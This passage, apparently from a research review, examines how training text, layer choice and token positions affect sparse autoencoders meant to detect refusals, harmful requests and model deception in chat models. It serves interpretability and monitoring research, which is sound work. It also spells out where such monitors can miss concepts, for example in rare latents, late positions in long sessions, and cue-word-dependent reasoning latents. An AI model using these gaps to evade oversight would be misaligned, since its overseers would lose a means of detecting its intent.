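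The result seems to conflict with *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), published by the same four researchers a few months earlier. They trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, then tested each on the other model. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the model predicted text about as well with either SAE's reconstructions.

The two reports varied different things. The transfer experiment varied only the model and trained every SAE on the Pile. A base-model SAE could therefore match a chat-model SAE even if both lacked a latent for harmful requests. The main measures were also averaged over ordinary Pile text, which contains few harmful requests and none of the control tokens that follow them in chat prompts.

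Some of the transfer results do suggest that the text matters. The team collected Mistral's replies to about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on them. The chat-model SAE explained 69% of the variance on Pile text but only 54% on the replies, where the base-model SAE explained 50%. For Mistral, then, changing the text lowered the explained variance by about 15 points, and changing the SAE lowered it by about 5. For Qwen, changing the SAE had a larger effect than changing the text. On Pile text run through the chat model, the base-model SAE explained 59% of the variance and the chat-model SAE 76%. Part of that gap probably comes from sparsity, because the base-model SAE used 18 latents per token and the chat-model SAE used 27.

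Transfer failed completely for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat fine-tuning. In all three models, it also failed for activations with extreme lengths, which made up under 1% of the total and which the team left out of the main comparison. The team fixed this for Mistral by training the base-model SAE on another 5 million chat-model activations.

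In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) later measured both changes in six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on web-based pretraining text. Switching the test text to LMSYS chats raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. On average, the text again mattered more, but neither change raised FVU much.

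Neither change hurt the Qwen2.5 models much. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on a lot of conversation, its base model may have represented harmful requests in chat format unusually well, and the base-model SAE's success with LMSYS text may not carry over to every other model family.

### Does the result hold for larger models?

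Kissane and colleagues called their work an interim report. They studied one small model and trained one SAE per condition, all with an older architecture that penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. Relying on a single SAE is a concern because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting point shared 30% of their 131,000 latents. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because three SAEs trained on some form of LMSYS text all reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. The older architecture was also the more stable one across random starts.

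Krzyzanowski had already seen a hint of this in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where the refusal direction was spread over many latents in a *Gemma Scope* SAE. That finding was part of the reason for the project. Galichin and colleagues give numbers for this model using a different SAE, with 65,536 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They selected the latents most active on harmful requests relative to harmless ones and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

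The best single latent reached a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and the best 64 together reached 0.51. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the direction's squared length that an approximation captures at its best scale, so the 64 latents captured about 26%. Galichin and colleagues allowed only positive coefficients, which excludes latents for harmless requests and probably lowers the score. Even so, doubling the width and using five times as much web text evidently did not produce a refusal latent like the one Kissane and colleagues found with chat data.

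Galichin and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They found that the 64-latent approximation substantially affected refusals, and they argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses features the base model already has. That may be right, and it would explain why SAEs trained on base models can work. But an SAE that needs 64 latents to capture a quarter of the direction is a poor tool for recognising refusals, whether or not the model has a feature for them. They did not run the refusal test on their chat-data SAEs, so their study cannot show how much training on chat data would have helped.

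Yeo and colleagues also used SAEs trained on base models, from *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*. They selected 20 latents for each harmful prompt, and changing these together altered how readily the model refused. But some latents were hard to interpret or had no obvious connection to refusal. Yeo and colleagues expect that training SAEs on chat-model activations would help, although in the Qwen comparison the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

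*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an individual latent connected with refusal in a web-trained SAE for Qwen3-4B. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, strengthening this latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%.

The search for that latent used only the tokens of a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist". Apologies and polite refusals are common on the web, so an SAE can learn their wording from training text that contains few harmful requests. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found something similar for questions that a model cannot answer. A *Qwen-Scope* SAE split the refusal direction of Qwen3-1.7B into latents for standard refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging. These latents describe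 the wording of a refusal, but a monitor for harmful requests has to detect what prompted it.

Kazei's results also raise a problem with using one direction as the target. The three candidate directions he obtained by different methods were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of about 0.64 to 0.16), yet moving activations along any of them changed most of the model's wrong answers into responses that began with a refusal. A latent can therefore influence refusal without lying close to the direction chosen as the target. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) looks for latents shared by different categories of refusal as well as latents specific to one category. The comparison by Kissane and colleagues is less exposed to this problem than a single score would be, because it used the same target for both SAEs and the top latents differed in meaning as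 well as in angle.

It is unclear how much a wider dictionary would make up for training on the wrong text. Kissane and colleagues suggested running their test on the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to about a million latents, but the later studies of refusal described here used SAEs with tens of thousands. By the $1/N$ rule, a million latents would lower the threshold about thirtyfold compared with Kissane and colleagues' SAE. In the invented example, the threshold would fall to one token in a million, which is still above the frequency of one in 2 million assumed for the Pile.

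They advised training an SAE on text from the relevant domain when an existing one fails. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) went further and trained an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct entirely on prompts from safety and instruction datasets, balanced between harmful and harmless. A reader of the 2024 report had asked whether training text could be too narrow. The reply was a guess that an SAE with few concepts to learn might use its spare latents for niche combinations of them, which would again scatter a single concept over many latents.

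## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: which layers and sites to train on

Kissane and colleagues could choose layer 13 because earlier work had found an effective refusal direction there. Researchers usually don't know in advance where in a model a dangerous concept is easiest to read. Google DeepMind largely avoided the choice by training SAEs at almost every location, first for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 (Gemma Scope) and then for Gemma 3 in December 2025 (Gemma Scope 2). Both suites are open, so other researchers can compare locations without training their own SAEs.

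### What the suites cover

Gemma Scope has SAEs at all three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma 2 27B it has only residual-stream SAEs, at layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if versions with different L0 are counted separately. The project used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Even so, SAEs with a million latents exist only for the residual stream, at three layers in each of the two smaller models.

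Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has a basic set of SAEs, and the four layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model have a larger set. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers numbered from 0, the suite contains the following:

| Layers | What the SAEs reconstruct | Widths | L0 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Each of the three sites | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
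| 9, 17, 22, 29 | Residual stream | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| 9, 17, 22, 29 | Attention output, MLP output | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| 9, 17, 22, 29 jointly | Residual stream at all four layers (a crosscoder, explained below) | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |

Gemma Scope tried several values of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and accepted whatever number of active latents (L0) each one produced. Gemma Scope 2 instead used a penalty that grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target.

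Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four layers for finding latents connected with a behavioural trait. It suggests the 256k width and an L0 of 30 to 60. The four layers sit at the same percentage depths in every model, so they are a sensible spread rather than the layers where any particular concept was strongest.

### What each site can show

An SAE on the MLP output describes only what that layer's MLP adds at the current token. If layer 9 wrote a concept into the residual stream and layer 17 did not change it, the MLP SAE at layer 17 may not represent it. An SAE on the attention output has the same limitation, but it describes what the layer brought in from earlier tokens.

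Both suites record the attention output just before the matrix that combines the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block), so a latent's direction there isn't directly comparable with a residual-stream direction such as the refusal direction $r$.

The residual stream combines the outputs of all layers up to that point, so an SAE trained on it suits a monitor that only has to detect a concept, not trace its source. Tracing how the model arrived at a refusal also requires SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs, because the residual stream alone doesn't show which component added what.

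Reconstruction error also changes along a text, in a pattern that differs by site. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error at the attention site rose over roughly the first 100 tokens and then levelled off. The residual-stream error also started near zero and rose, but took longer to level off. The MLP error peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. A residual-stream SAE may therefore look better on 20-token harmful requests than on 1,000-token web pages just because the requests are short, so a fair comparison needs ordinary text of the same length.

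### Similar FVU, different damage

In both suites, FVU was roughly similar across the three sites, but replacing activations with reconstructions hurt next-token prediction more at the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this happens because everything later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention block adds only a small part of it.

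The size of the effect follows from the definition of FVU. Let $F$ be the FVU of an SAE on the MLP output $m$, and let $s$ be the residual stream to which the layer adds $m$. As a share of the stream's variance, the SAE's error is

$$F \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

Suppose the MLP output has 2% of the variance of the residual stream, and both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2. The residual-stream SAE then introduces an error equal to 20% of the stream's variance, while the MLP SAE introduces an error of 0.4%, fifty times smaller.

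A small increase in prediction loss at an MLP site is therefore weak evidence that the SAE there is good, and choosing between sites on that basis would be a mistake. The "loss recovered" score in the refusal comparison partly corrects for this, because it compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the same site to zero.

### Why each layer needs its own scale

Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each site and layer by a constant $C$, so one set of training settings could serve many layers. Without this step, if activations at layer 29 were ten times as long as those at layer 9, the squared errors would be about a hundred times as large, and $\lambda$ would have to grow by the same factor.

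Users of the released SAEs don't have to rescale anything, because the team folded the constant $C$ into the parameters after training. This multiplied the thresholds and offsets by $C$ and left the encoder and decoder matrices unchanged. It also multiplied every latent's strength by $C$, so a strength of 40 at layer 9 can mean something quite different from a strength of 40 at layer 29. A monitor that combines several layers should therefore set a separate threshold for each latent.

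### Features spread over several layers

Cross-layer superposition is a deeper problem with training one SAE per layer, and was one of the reasons for using the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. If the MLPs in layers 10, 11 and 12 each write a third of a signal for "this request is harmful", an MLP SAE at layer 11 is trained on only a third of the signal, while a residual-stream SAE after layer 12 is trained on all of it. But the signal may then persist for twenty layers, and twenty separate SAEs may each learn a latent for it, with nothing to show that these latents represent the same feature.

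A crosscoder handles this by learning one dictionary for several layers. In the version in Gemma Scope 2, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$, the model is

$$f^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{m} = b_{\text{dec}}^{m} + \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m} f^{\ell}$$

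A latent that reads from layer 9 can thus represent the same concept at layers 17, 22 and 29. McDougall and colleagues call the design "weakly causal" because no latent can use a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one. They normalise each layer separately here too, since otherwise the layers with the largest activation norms would dominate the total error.

An ordinary transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its latents describe the MLP's computation and not just the result. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads the MLP input at one layer helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Researchers can use cross-layer transcoders to trace which latents led the model to predict a particular next token. McDougall and colleagues found that these traces were simpler than those from single-layer transcoders, because fewer latents accounted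 for a given share of the influence on the prediction.

The cost comes from the decoder, which needs a matrix for every pair of a reading layer and an equal or later layer. For $L$ layers that makes $L(L+1)/2$ matrices:

- 10 for a crosscoder on four layers
- 351 for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B
- 1,953 for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B

If every layer has the same number of latents, a cross-layer transcoder's parameters grow with the square of the number of layers, $L$, and so does the computation in a straightforward implementation. McDougall and colleagues made the computation grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive latents, but the number of parameters still grew quadratically, so they had to split the parameters across many devices. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, but released crosscoders on four layers for all five model sizes.

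To save more compute, Gemma Scope 2 built its multi-layer models, called crosscoders, from single-layer SAEs that were already trained. Starting from the earliest layer, it took the first part of each SAE's list of latents and skipped any that closely matched a latent already chosen from an earlier layer. The latents' directions stayed fairly similar during further training. This suggests that single-layer SAEs already contain much of what a crosscoder needs, though starting from these latents may itself have kept training from changing them much.

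This shortcut probably makes rare concepts more likely to be missed. The training method puts the latents that matter most for reconstruction at the start of each SAE's list, and McDougall and colleagues found that early latents are active considerably more often than late ones. Because the shortcut takes only the first part of each list, a crosscoder may start without a rare latent that one of the single-layer SAEs had.

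For detecting a dangerous request, I expect a residual-stream SAE after the last contributing layer to capture most of the benefit using far less compute.

 Crosscoders are more useful for finding out where in the model a concept first appears.

### SAEs for the chat models

For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for one chat model, Gemma 2 9B, on pretraining documents wrapped in its chat format. Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every SAE. To make these, McDougall and colleagues had the matching Gemma model answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then fine-tuned each pretraining SAE on these rollouts instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning was faster and kept L0 more stable, and it lets researchers compare each latent before and after.

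The new text should help with refusals, since Kissane and colleagues found their refusal latents by training on LMSYS conversations. Rollouts also contain the model's own refusals, which web pages lack. But people chatting with a model rarely give it a reason to deceive them, so these prompts probably add little coverage of deception.

Starting from a pretraining SAE assumes that fine-tuning the language model preserves most of its features. For harmful intent, this may be less true of Gemma 3 than of other models. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in the base and chat versions of four small models. The two directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, but 73 degrees apart in Gemma 3 1B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the base model's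 direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the Gemma chat model, while the chat model's own direction detected 75.1%. The chat version of Gemma Scope 2 is therefore the better starting point for studying harmful requests to a chat model, though it is worth checking whether fine-tuning gave it a latent near the new direction.

The published evaluations don't establish whether the SAEs cover harmful or deceptive contexts. Unless otherwise stated, both suites' results are for text from the pretraining distribution, excluding special tokens. An outside evaluation, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. It found an FVU of 0.23 for a 16k-latent SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 38, and 0.12 for a 64k-latent SAE with an L0 of 118.

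Lieberum and colleagues ran two tests on other text. On the Pile, their SAEs harmed prediction least on formulaic mathematics and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is weak because the training text was mostly English. They also tested base-model SAEs on 1,024 rollouts from the Gemma 2 9B chat model. These SAEs raised the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap was larger on FVU. One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a test based on prediction loss could miss the latents that a safety researcher wants.

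### Where harmful intent is easiest to read

Comparing layers with probes takes only a few hundred labelled prompts. *Learning to Stay Safe* trained probes on single layers and found that those on both early and final layers separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of about 0.9.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Results in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also varied between model families. A high AUROC in an early layer may come from single words such as "bomb" rather than the intent of the request.

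*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured the projection of prompts' activations onto a harm direction at each layer. The average projection rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. This fits the idea that a model computes a request's intent gradually across layers. But activations with larger norms give larger projections even when the prompts are no easier to tell apart, so the rise doesn't prove that the last layer is best.

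Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then chose the layer with the highest AUROC on another 50 of each. He repeated this for different ways of reading the prompt. The last column below uses the largest value of each activation coordinate across the request.

| Chat model | Number of layers | Last token, no chat format | Last token, chat format | Largest values, chat format |
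|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The best layer was between 50% and 75% of the way through the model when reading the last token in chat format, which is also where Arditi and colleagues look for the refusal direction. In two of the models, reading the whole request instead moved the best layer by four or eight layers, so the choice of layer depends on the token positions a monitor will use. In Gemma 3 1B, the best layers were 15 and 16. Neither is among the four layers with a larger set of SAEs, the nearest of which are 13 and 17, but the basic set includes SAEs for both 15 and 16.

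These exact layer numbers are uncertain because scores were close to 1 and there were only 50 prompts of each kind, so neighbouring layers could easily tie or swap places. The results also depend on the type of probe. In Qwen2.5, probes that measured position along a direction fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 when they used the largest values without chat format. A probe that measured angles stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the information was present in those layers even though the simpler probes did not detect it.

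The toxicity experiments in *Qwen-Scope* are closer to the present question because they compare SAE latents across layers. For each latent $j$ at layer $\ell$, the Qwen team computed how much more often it was active in toxic texts than in clean ones, and scored the layer by its best latent:

$$d^{(\ell)} = \max_j \big[\,P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})\,\big]$$

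The layer with the highest score usually classified new texts best or nearly best. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, English toxicity was easiest to detect in a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers, where a few latents gave an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that were flagged with the share of flagged texts that were toxic). Combining the best latents from several layers helped most in languages where no single layer did well.

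*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes on attention or MLP outputs consistently did better than probes on the residual stream. However, each probe combined activations from all layers, whereas an ordinary SAE uses activations from only one. At a single layer, the residual stream may still be the better choice, because it includes what earlier layers contributed.

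### Scan with probes, then train

These results suggest choosing a layer by first collecting at least 100 examples of the concept and 100 harmless ones, in the format the model will receive in use, and removing superficial differences between the two sets. Llorente-Saguer found that his harmful prompts ended with a full stop and most of his harmless ones did not, and this difference alone was enough for an AUROC above 0.99.

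You can then run the model once on each example, save the activations from every layer at the token positions where the monitor will operate, and fit one probe per layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used a standard logistic regression on the last token of 400 to 600 posts, with five-fold cross-validation. Llorente-Saguer ran his main experiments on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Training SAEs instead would take hundreds of millions of activations per layer.

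It helps to test the probes on examples from a different source, including harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also helps to compare how many harmful prompts the probe at each layer catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, because AUROC hides large differences near its maximum. Two of Llorente-Saguer's methods had average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 but caught 71% and 80% of harmful prompts at that rate. Measuring detection at a 1% false-alarm rate takes several hundred harmless prompts, because with only 50, a single false alarm is already a 2% rate.

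A good choice is a layer in the middle of a run of neighbouring layers that all do well. If an open SAE already exists there, it makes sense to compute the Qwen team's score for its latents before training anything. If no latent separates the examples, the next step is to train a new SAE at that layer on text that contains the concept. A second SAE at another good layer is a reasonable precaution.

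The scan can rule out poor layers, but it can't guarantee that an SAE will learn the concept. A probe can use any direction that separates its labelled examples, but an SAE trains without labels and may not learn a latent for that direction. The Pile SAE in the refusal comparison had no clear refusal latent, even though the refusal direction was present at its layer. The experiments above used text that users or other people wrote. Deception by the model happens in its replies, so a scan for deception needs activations from replies and may favour different layers.

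### Sharing an SAE between layers, and the suites of 2026

When the scan finds several good layers, one SAE can train on activations from a group of them, with each layer's activations having their own scale. Groups of four would reduce the 26 SAEs for Gemma 3 1B's residual stream to seven. Grouping works well if a concept keeps nearly the same direction across the group, since one latent can represent it at every layer.

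If a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, the SAE needs a separate latent for each layer. In a group of $g$ layers, each of these latents is active on only $\pi_c/g$ of the training activations, where $\pi_c$ is the fraction of a single layer's activations that contain the concept. A concept just common enough to get a latent in a single-layer SAE could then be left without one. Sharing one SAE across all layers saves the most compute but carries the greatest risk of missing rare concepts, so small groups of neighbouring layers are safer.

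Two suites from 2026 reduce the need to train SAEs from scratch. *Qwen-Scope* has residual-stream SAEs at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. All seven are base models except Qwen3.5-27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* covers chat models, with SAEs at all three sites for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B and at some residual-stream layers for Qwen3-8B. Both suites make it easy to get an SAE for the layer that a scan identifies, but neither was trained on text chosen for its relevance to safety, so the SAE at a good layer may still lack the latent that a safety researcher needs.

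## Instruction-tuned models: which token positions enter the training set

After choosing a layer, a team must decide which tokens in each text to record activations for. This is harder for a chat model than for a base model because the chat format surrounds each message with control tokens, and the usual way of packing texts can put two unrelated conversations in one context.

### Joined blocks and single conversations

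Most SAE pipelines prepare text as in pretraining, by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into fixed-length blocks, often of 2,048 tokens. They then run the model on each block. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, argue that this harms SAEs for chat models. Tokens in the second conversation of a block can attend to the first, so a reply about cooking may carry traces of an unrelated question about tax, which add noise to the SAE's training. Their method, FAST, puts each conversation into the model's chat format and processes it alone, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.

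They trained SAEs on blocks cut from the Pile, on blocks of joined conversations, and on the same conversations one at a time. The conversations came from five public collections and numbered about 4.8 million after the team removed near-duplicates. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream at three to five layers of each of seven chat models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE trained on about 41 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smallest token count in *Gemma Scope*.

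The table shows the block-trained SAE's squared error divided by the FAST-trained SAE's, on 5,000 held-out conversations, for some of these SAEs. A value above 1 means the block-trained SAE did worse. Standard SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' strengths, while JumpReLU SAEs, the type in *Gemma Scope*, penalise the number of active latents and learn a threshold for each latent.

| Model, layer and SAE type | All tokens, Pile blocks | All tokens, chat blocks | Special tokens, Pile blocks | Special tokens, chat blocks |
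|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18, standard | 1.5 | 1.1 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18, JumpReLU | 6.0 | 5.0 | 54 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20, JumpReLU | 4.7 | 1.7 | 40 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14, JumpReLU | 54 | 32 | 7,500 | 4,400 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4, JumpReLU | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the 23-fold difference in the first row, the paper's headline comparison, comes from changing the text. Replacing the Pile with conversations cut the special-token error about 13-fold, and processing the conversations separately cut it by another factor of 1.8. Chat text also made a large difference in the refusal experiments.

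FAST sometimes did worse than block training. At layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B, its error over all tokens was more than 20 times that of either block-trained SAE. Li and colleagues also measured how far the reconstructions shifted the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. FAST shifted them least in 11 of 12 configurations, but on special tokens in Qwen2.5-7B it shifted them about 50 times as much as the SAE trained on chat blocks did. They fixed the sparsity penalty rather than L0, so some of these differences may only reflect how many latents were active.

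Limiting FAST to 2,048 tokens barely changed its results on Llama-3.1-8B, so longer contexts don't account for its advantage. When the team put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, the SAE's gradients became noisier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the signal-to-noise ratio after 100 steps fell from 0.37 to 0.20. This supports the idea that unrelated text interferes with training, though the experiment tracked only the first 100 steps and didn't measure the quality of a finished SAE.

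Interpretability scores are the better evidence for separate processing. GPT-4o rated the consistency of the five contexts that most strongly activated each latent, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of latents scored 4 or 5 with FAST, compared with 10.2% for chat blocks and 7.0% for Pile blocks. On this measure, separate processing mattered more than the change of text. But a latent that always responds to the same control token would score 5, and such latents may not be what a safety researcher is looking for.

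### Why one token can dominate the loss

The factor of 4,400 for Qwen2.5-1.5B probably comes more from the first token of each conversation than from noise from unrelated text. In many language models, the first token is an "attention sink", meaning that it receives a disproportionate share of later tokens' attention. The usual explanation, described in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a few coordinates of the first token's vector become extremely large. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these massive activations often exceed normal values by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers. Researchers most often train SAEs on those layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer, so two neighbouring layers may need different treatment.

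Squared error makes the imbalance much worse. Suppose the first token in a 1,024-token text has an activation of length 100 and the others each have length 1. The first token's squared length is 10,000, about ten times the combined 1,023 of the others. An SAE that reconstructs the first token perfectly but leaves half the variance of the others unexplained would have an FVU of about 0.05 over the whole text, even though its FVU on the other tokens is 0.5.

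The long activation also distorts normalisation. If a pipeline scales all activations so that their mean squared length is 1, the squared length of an ordinary token in this example shrinks to about 0.09. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ chosen for activations of length 1 is about eleven times too strict for nearly every token in the text.

Leaving out the first token usually loses no information. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if every text opens with the same marker, that marker has the same activation whatever follows it. The first token is an attention sink, but *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also found sinks at line breaks, full stops, commas and words such as "the" and "of".

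The errors that Li and colleagues published fit this explanation. They trained eight JumpReLU SAEs on blocks for layers 4 and 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The special-token error varied by a factor of 2.6 among these SAEs, but the error over all tokens was always about 1.1% of the special-token error. That percentage would have varied too if ordinary tokens had contributed much, so nearly all the error must have come from special tokens, most likely the marker that opens every conversation in Qwen's chat format. The marker's activation is massive in first position, but a block usually starts in the middle of a text, so a block-trained SAE would rarely have trained on the marker there, whereas FAST includes it once per conversation.

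This would also explain why some block-trained SAEs damaged the model's predictions so badly. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, inserting the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 40% to 51% with block training and left it almost unchanged with FAST. Later tokens attend heavily to the first one, so a bad reconstruction there could affect the whole conversation. In that case, block training might do much better in these models if the evaluation left the first token at its original value. This would be easy to test before concluding that joined conversations ruin an SAE.

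### What the Gemma Scope teams left out

Lieberum and colleagues trained the base-model SAEs in *Gemma Scope* on all tokens except start markers, end markers and padding. For the Gemma 2 9B chat model, they wrapped the documents in the chat format and left out only the prefix that opens the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger norms and are identical in every document. They kept the prefix that opens the model's turn, so these SAEs were trained on the positions after the user's message, where refusal latents are most active. However, the user's message was a pretraining document and seldom a request.

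Masking tokens in evaluation is separate from excluding them from training. Both *Gemma Scope* reports exclude start markers, end markers and padding when they average L0, FVU and prediction loss. Their published scores therefore don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct those tokens.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues report this evaluation mask but no training mask. They describe their training in detail only where it differs from the first suite's, so they probably left the same three kinds of token out of training. They don't say whether they also skipped the user prefix for the chat SAEs, which they trained on real conversations. Anyone planning to monitor control tokens with these SAEs should first measure reconstruction error at those positions.

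### Which control tokens to keep

Dropping every special token would make training steadier, but it would also discard positions where a chat model represents its judgement of a request. Another reason to keep some of them is that latents connected with special tokens clearly affect what the model writes. Li and colleagues strengthened these latents on 1,010 instructions and found that moderate strengthening improved the replies, while strong strengthening made them repetitive. They conclude that the latents encode essential reasoning abilities, but that goes too far, since many interventions can alter the quality of a reply.

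I think pipelines should select tokens by position and norm instead of by token type. A control token before the first message can't carry information about it, so a pipeline can safely drop that token if its norm is extreme. Control tokens after a message can carry information about the request and should stay. These include the marker that opens the user's second turn, because it comes after the whole first exchange.

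You can format a few hundred conversations, run the model on them once and plot the activation norm at each position in the chosen layer. The positions to drop are those with extreme norms and nearly the same vector in every conversation. If a control token after the request also has an extreme norm, scaling down its activation seems safer than dropping it. The same plot is useful before trying any method that selects high-norm activations. None of these teams trained otherwise identical SAEs with and without control tokens, so this advice is based on how attention works.

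### Prompts, replies and written reasoning

If a pipeline keeps every token of a conversation, most of the activations usually come from replies. For a 50-token request with a 450-token reply, the reply supplies 90% of them. Whether that is good depends on what the SAE is for, since instructions alone were enough to find the refusal direction.

Who wrote the reply may also matter. Two of the collections that Li and colleagues used contain replies from ChatGPT and from 25 different language models, so their SAEs learned from a model reading other models' text. McDougall and colleagues had each Gemma model answer the prompts itself. I would prefer the second approach for deception, because a model reading a lie in someone else's reply may not be in the same state as a model telling one. Neither team compared the two kinds of reply on the same prompts.

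An SAE trained on written reasoning may learn the vocabulary of reasoning without learning what the model is doing. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with backtracking, where a model abandons one line of thought and tries another. A latent for the word "wait" is active in many backtracking passages, but it is also active in "Please wait by the entrance", and it misses a change of plan expressed in other words. When the researchers removed the cue words, both kinds of token-level SAE they tested detected less than 5% of the backtracking.

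They trained all their SAEs on the Pile, so training on reasoning traces might have helped, but they did not test that. Instead, they trained a Mean-Chunk SAE to reconstruct the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, and it detected 66% of the backtracking without cue words. Averaging weakens any signal confined to one position, which is a drawback for safety monitoring. In a 128-token passage, a control token that marks a coming refusal contributes less than 1% of the average.

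### Early and late positions

The longer the training texts, the smaller the share of activations that come from early positions. The first 100 positions provide about 10% of activations in texts of 1,024 tokens, but only 1.2% in texts of 8,192 tokens. Short harmful requests mostly occur near the start of a conversation, so a pipeline that uses only long documents takes a smaller share of its activations from the positions where a monitor would encounter these requests.

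Lieberum and colleagues found lower reconstruction error on early tokens. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions also seemed to harm its predictions slightly less on the first few tokens, though those results were noisy. Their main evaluation used texts of 1,024 tokens, which is short compared with the long working sessions of current AI agents.

In the comparison between the two versions of FAST, raising the length limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens lowered the squared error by about 10%. However, 96.6% of the training conversations were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so the higher limit changed few of them. The comparison did not test whether an SAE trained on short chats still works 50,000 tokens into a session. A team that wants to monitor such sessions should include late positions in both training data and evaluation.

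### How many tokens to take from each text, and in what order

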